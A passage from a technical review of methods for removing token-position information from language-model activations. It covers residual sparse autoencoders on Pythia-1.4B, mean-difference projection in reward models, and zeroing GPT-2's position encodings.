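Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use a regression method that could be adapted to position. They predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's and train a sparse autoencoder on the part the regression doesn't explain. In Pythia-1.4B, these autoencoders reconstructed less of the original variance than ordinary ones (78–86% compared with 82–90%), but their latents duplicated one another less. They also preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers replaced activations at four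 layers with reconstructions, each computed from the unmodified model's activations.

This probably removes position information that a later layer has simply carried forward. But the first autoencoder trains on activations with only the overall average subtracted, so it still has to represent position. Using functions of token index as the predictors would target position directly, but it would carry the same risk of deleting content that tends to occur at particular positions.

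*One Bias After Another* (2026) applies projection to reward models, language models that score answers. It subtracts the average activation for examples without an unwanted property from the average for examples with it, then projects out the resulting direction before the model computes its score. For two classes, removing all of this direction makes their averages equal, which meets LEACE's condition. The same procedure could remove the direction that separates early tokens from late ones, but it would also remove any typical difference in content between them.

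Another option is to prevent position information from entering the model. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), which compares language models with brain scans, extracts every activation a second time with the position encodings set to zero. Zeroing the encodings changes what the model computes as well as what it represents about position, and it makes GPT-2's predictions worse. The causal mask also remains, and it is another source of position information.
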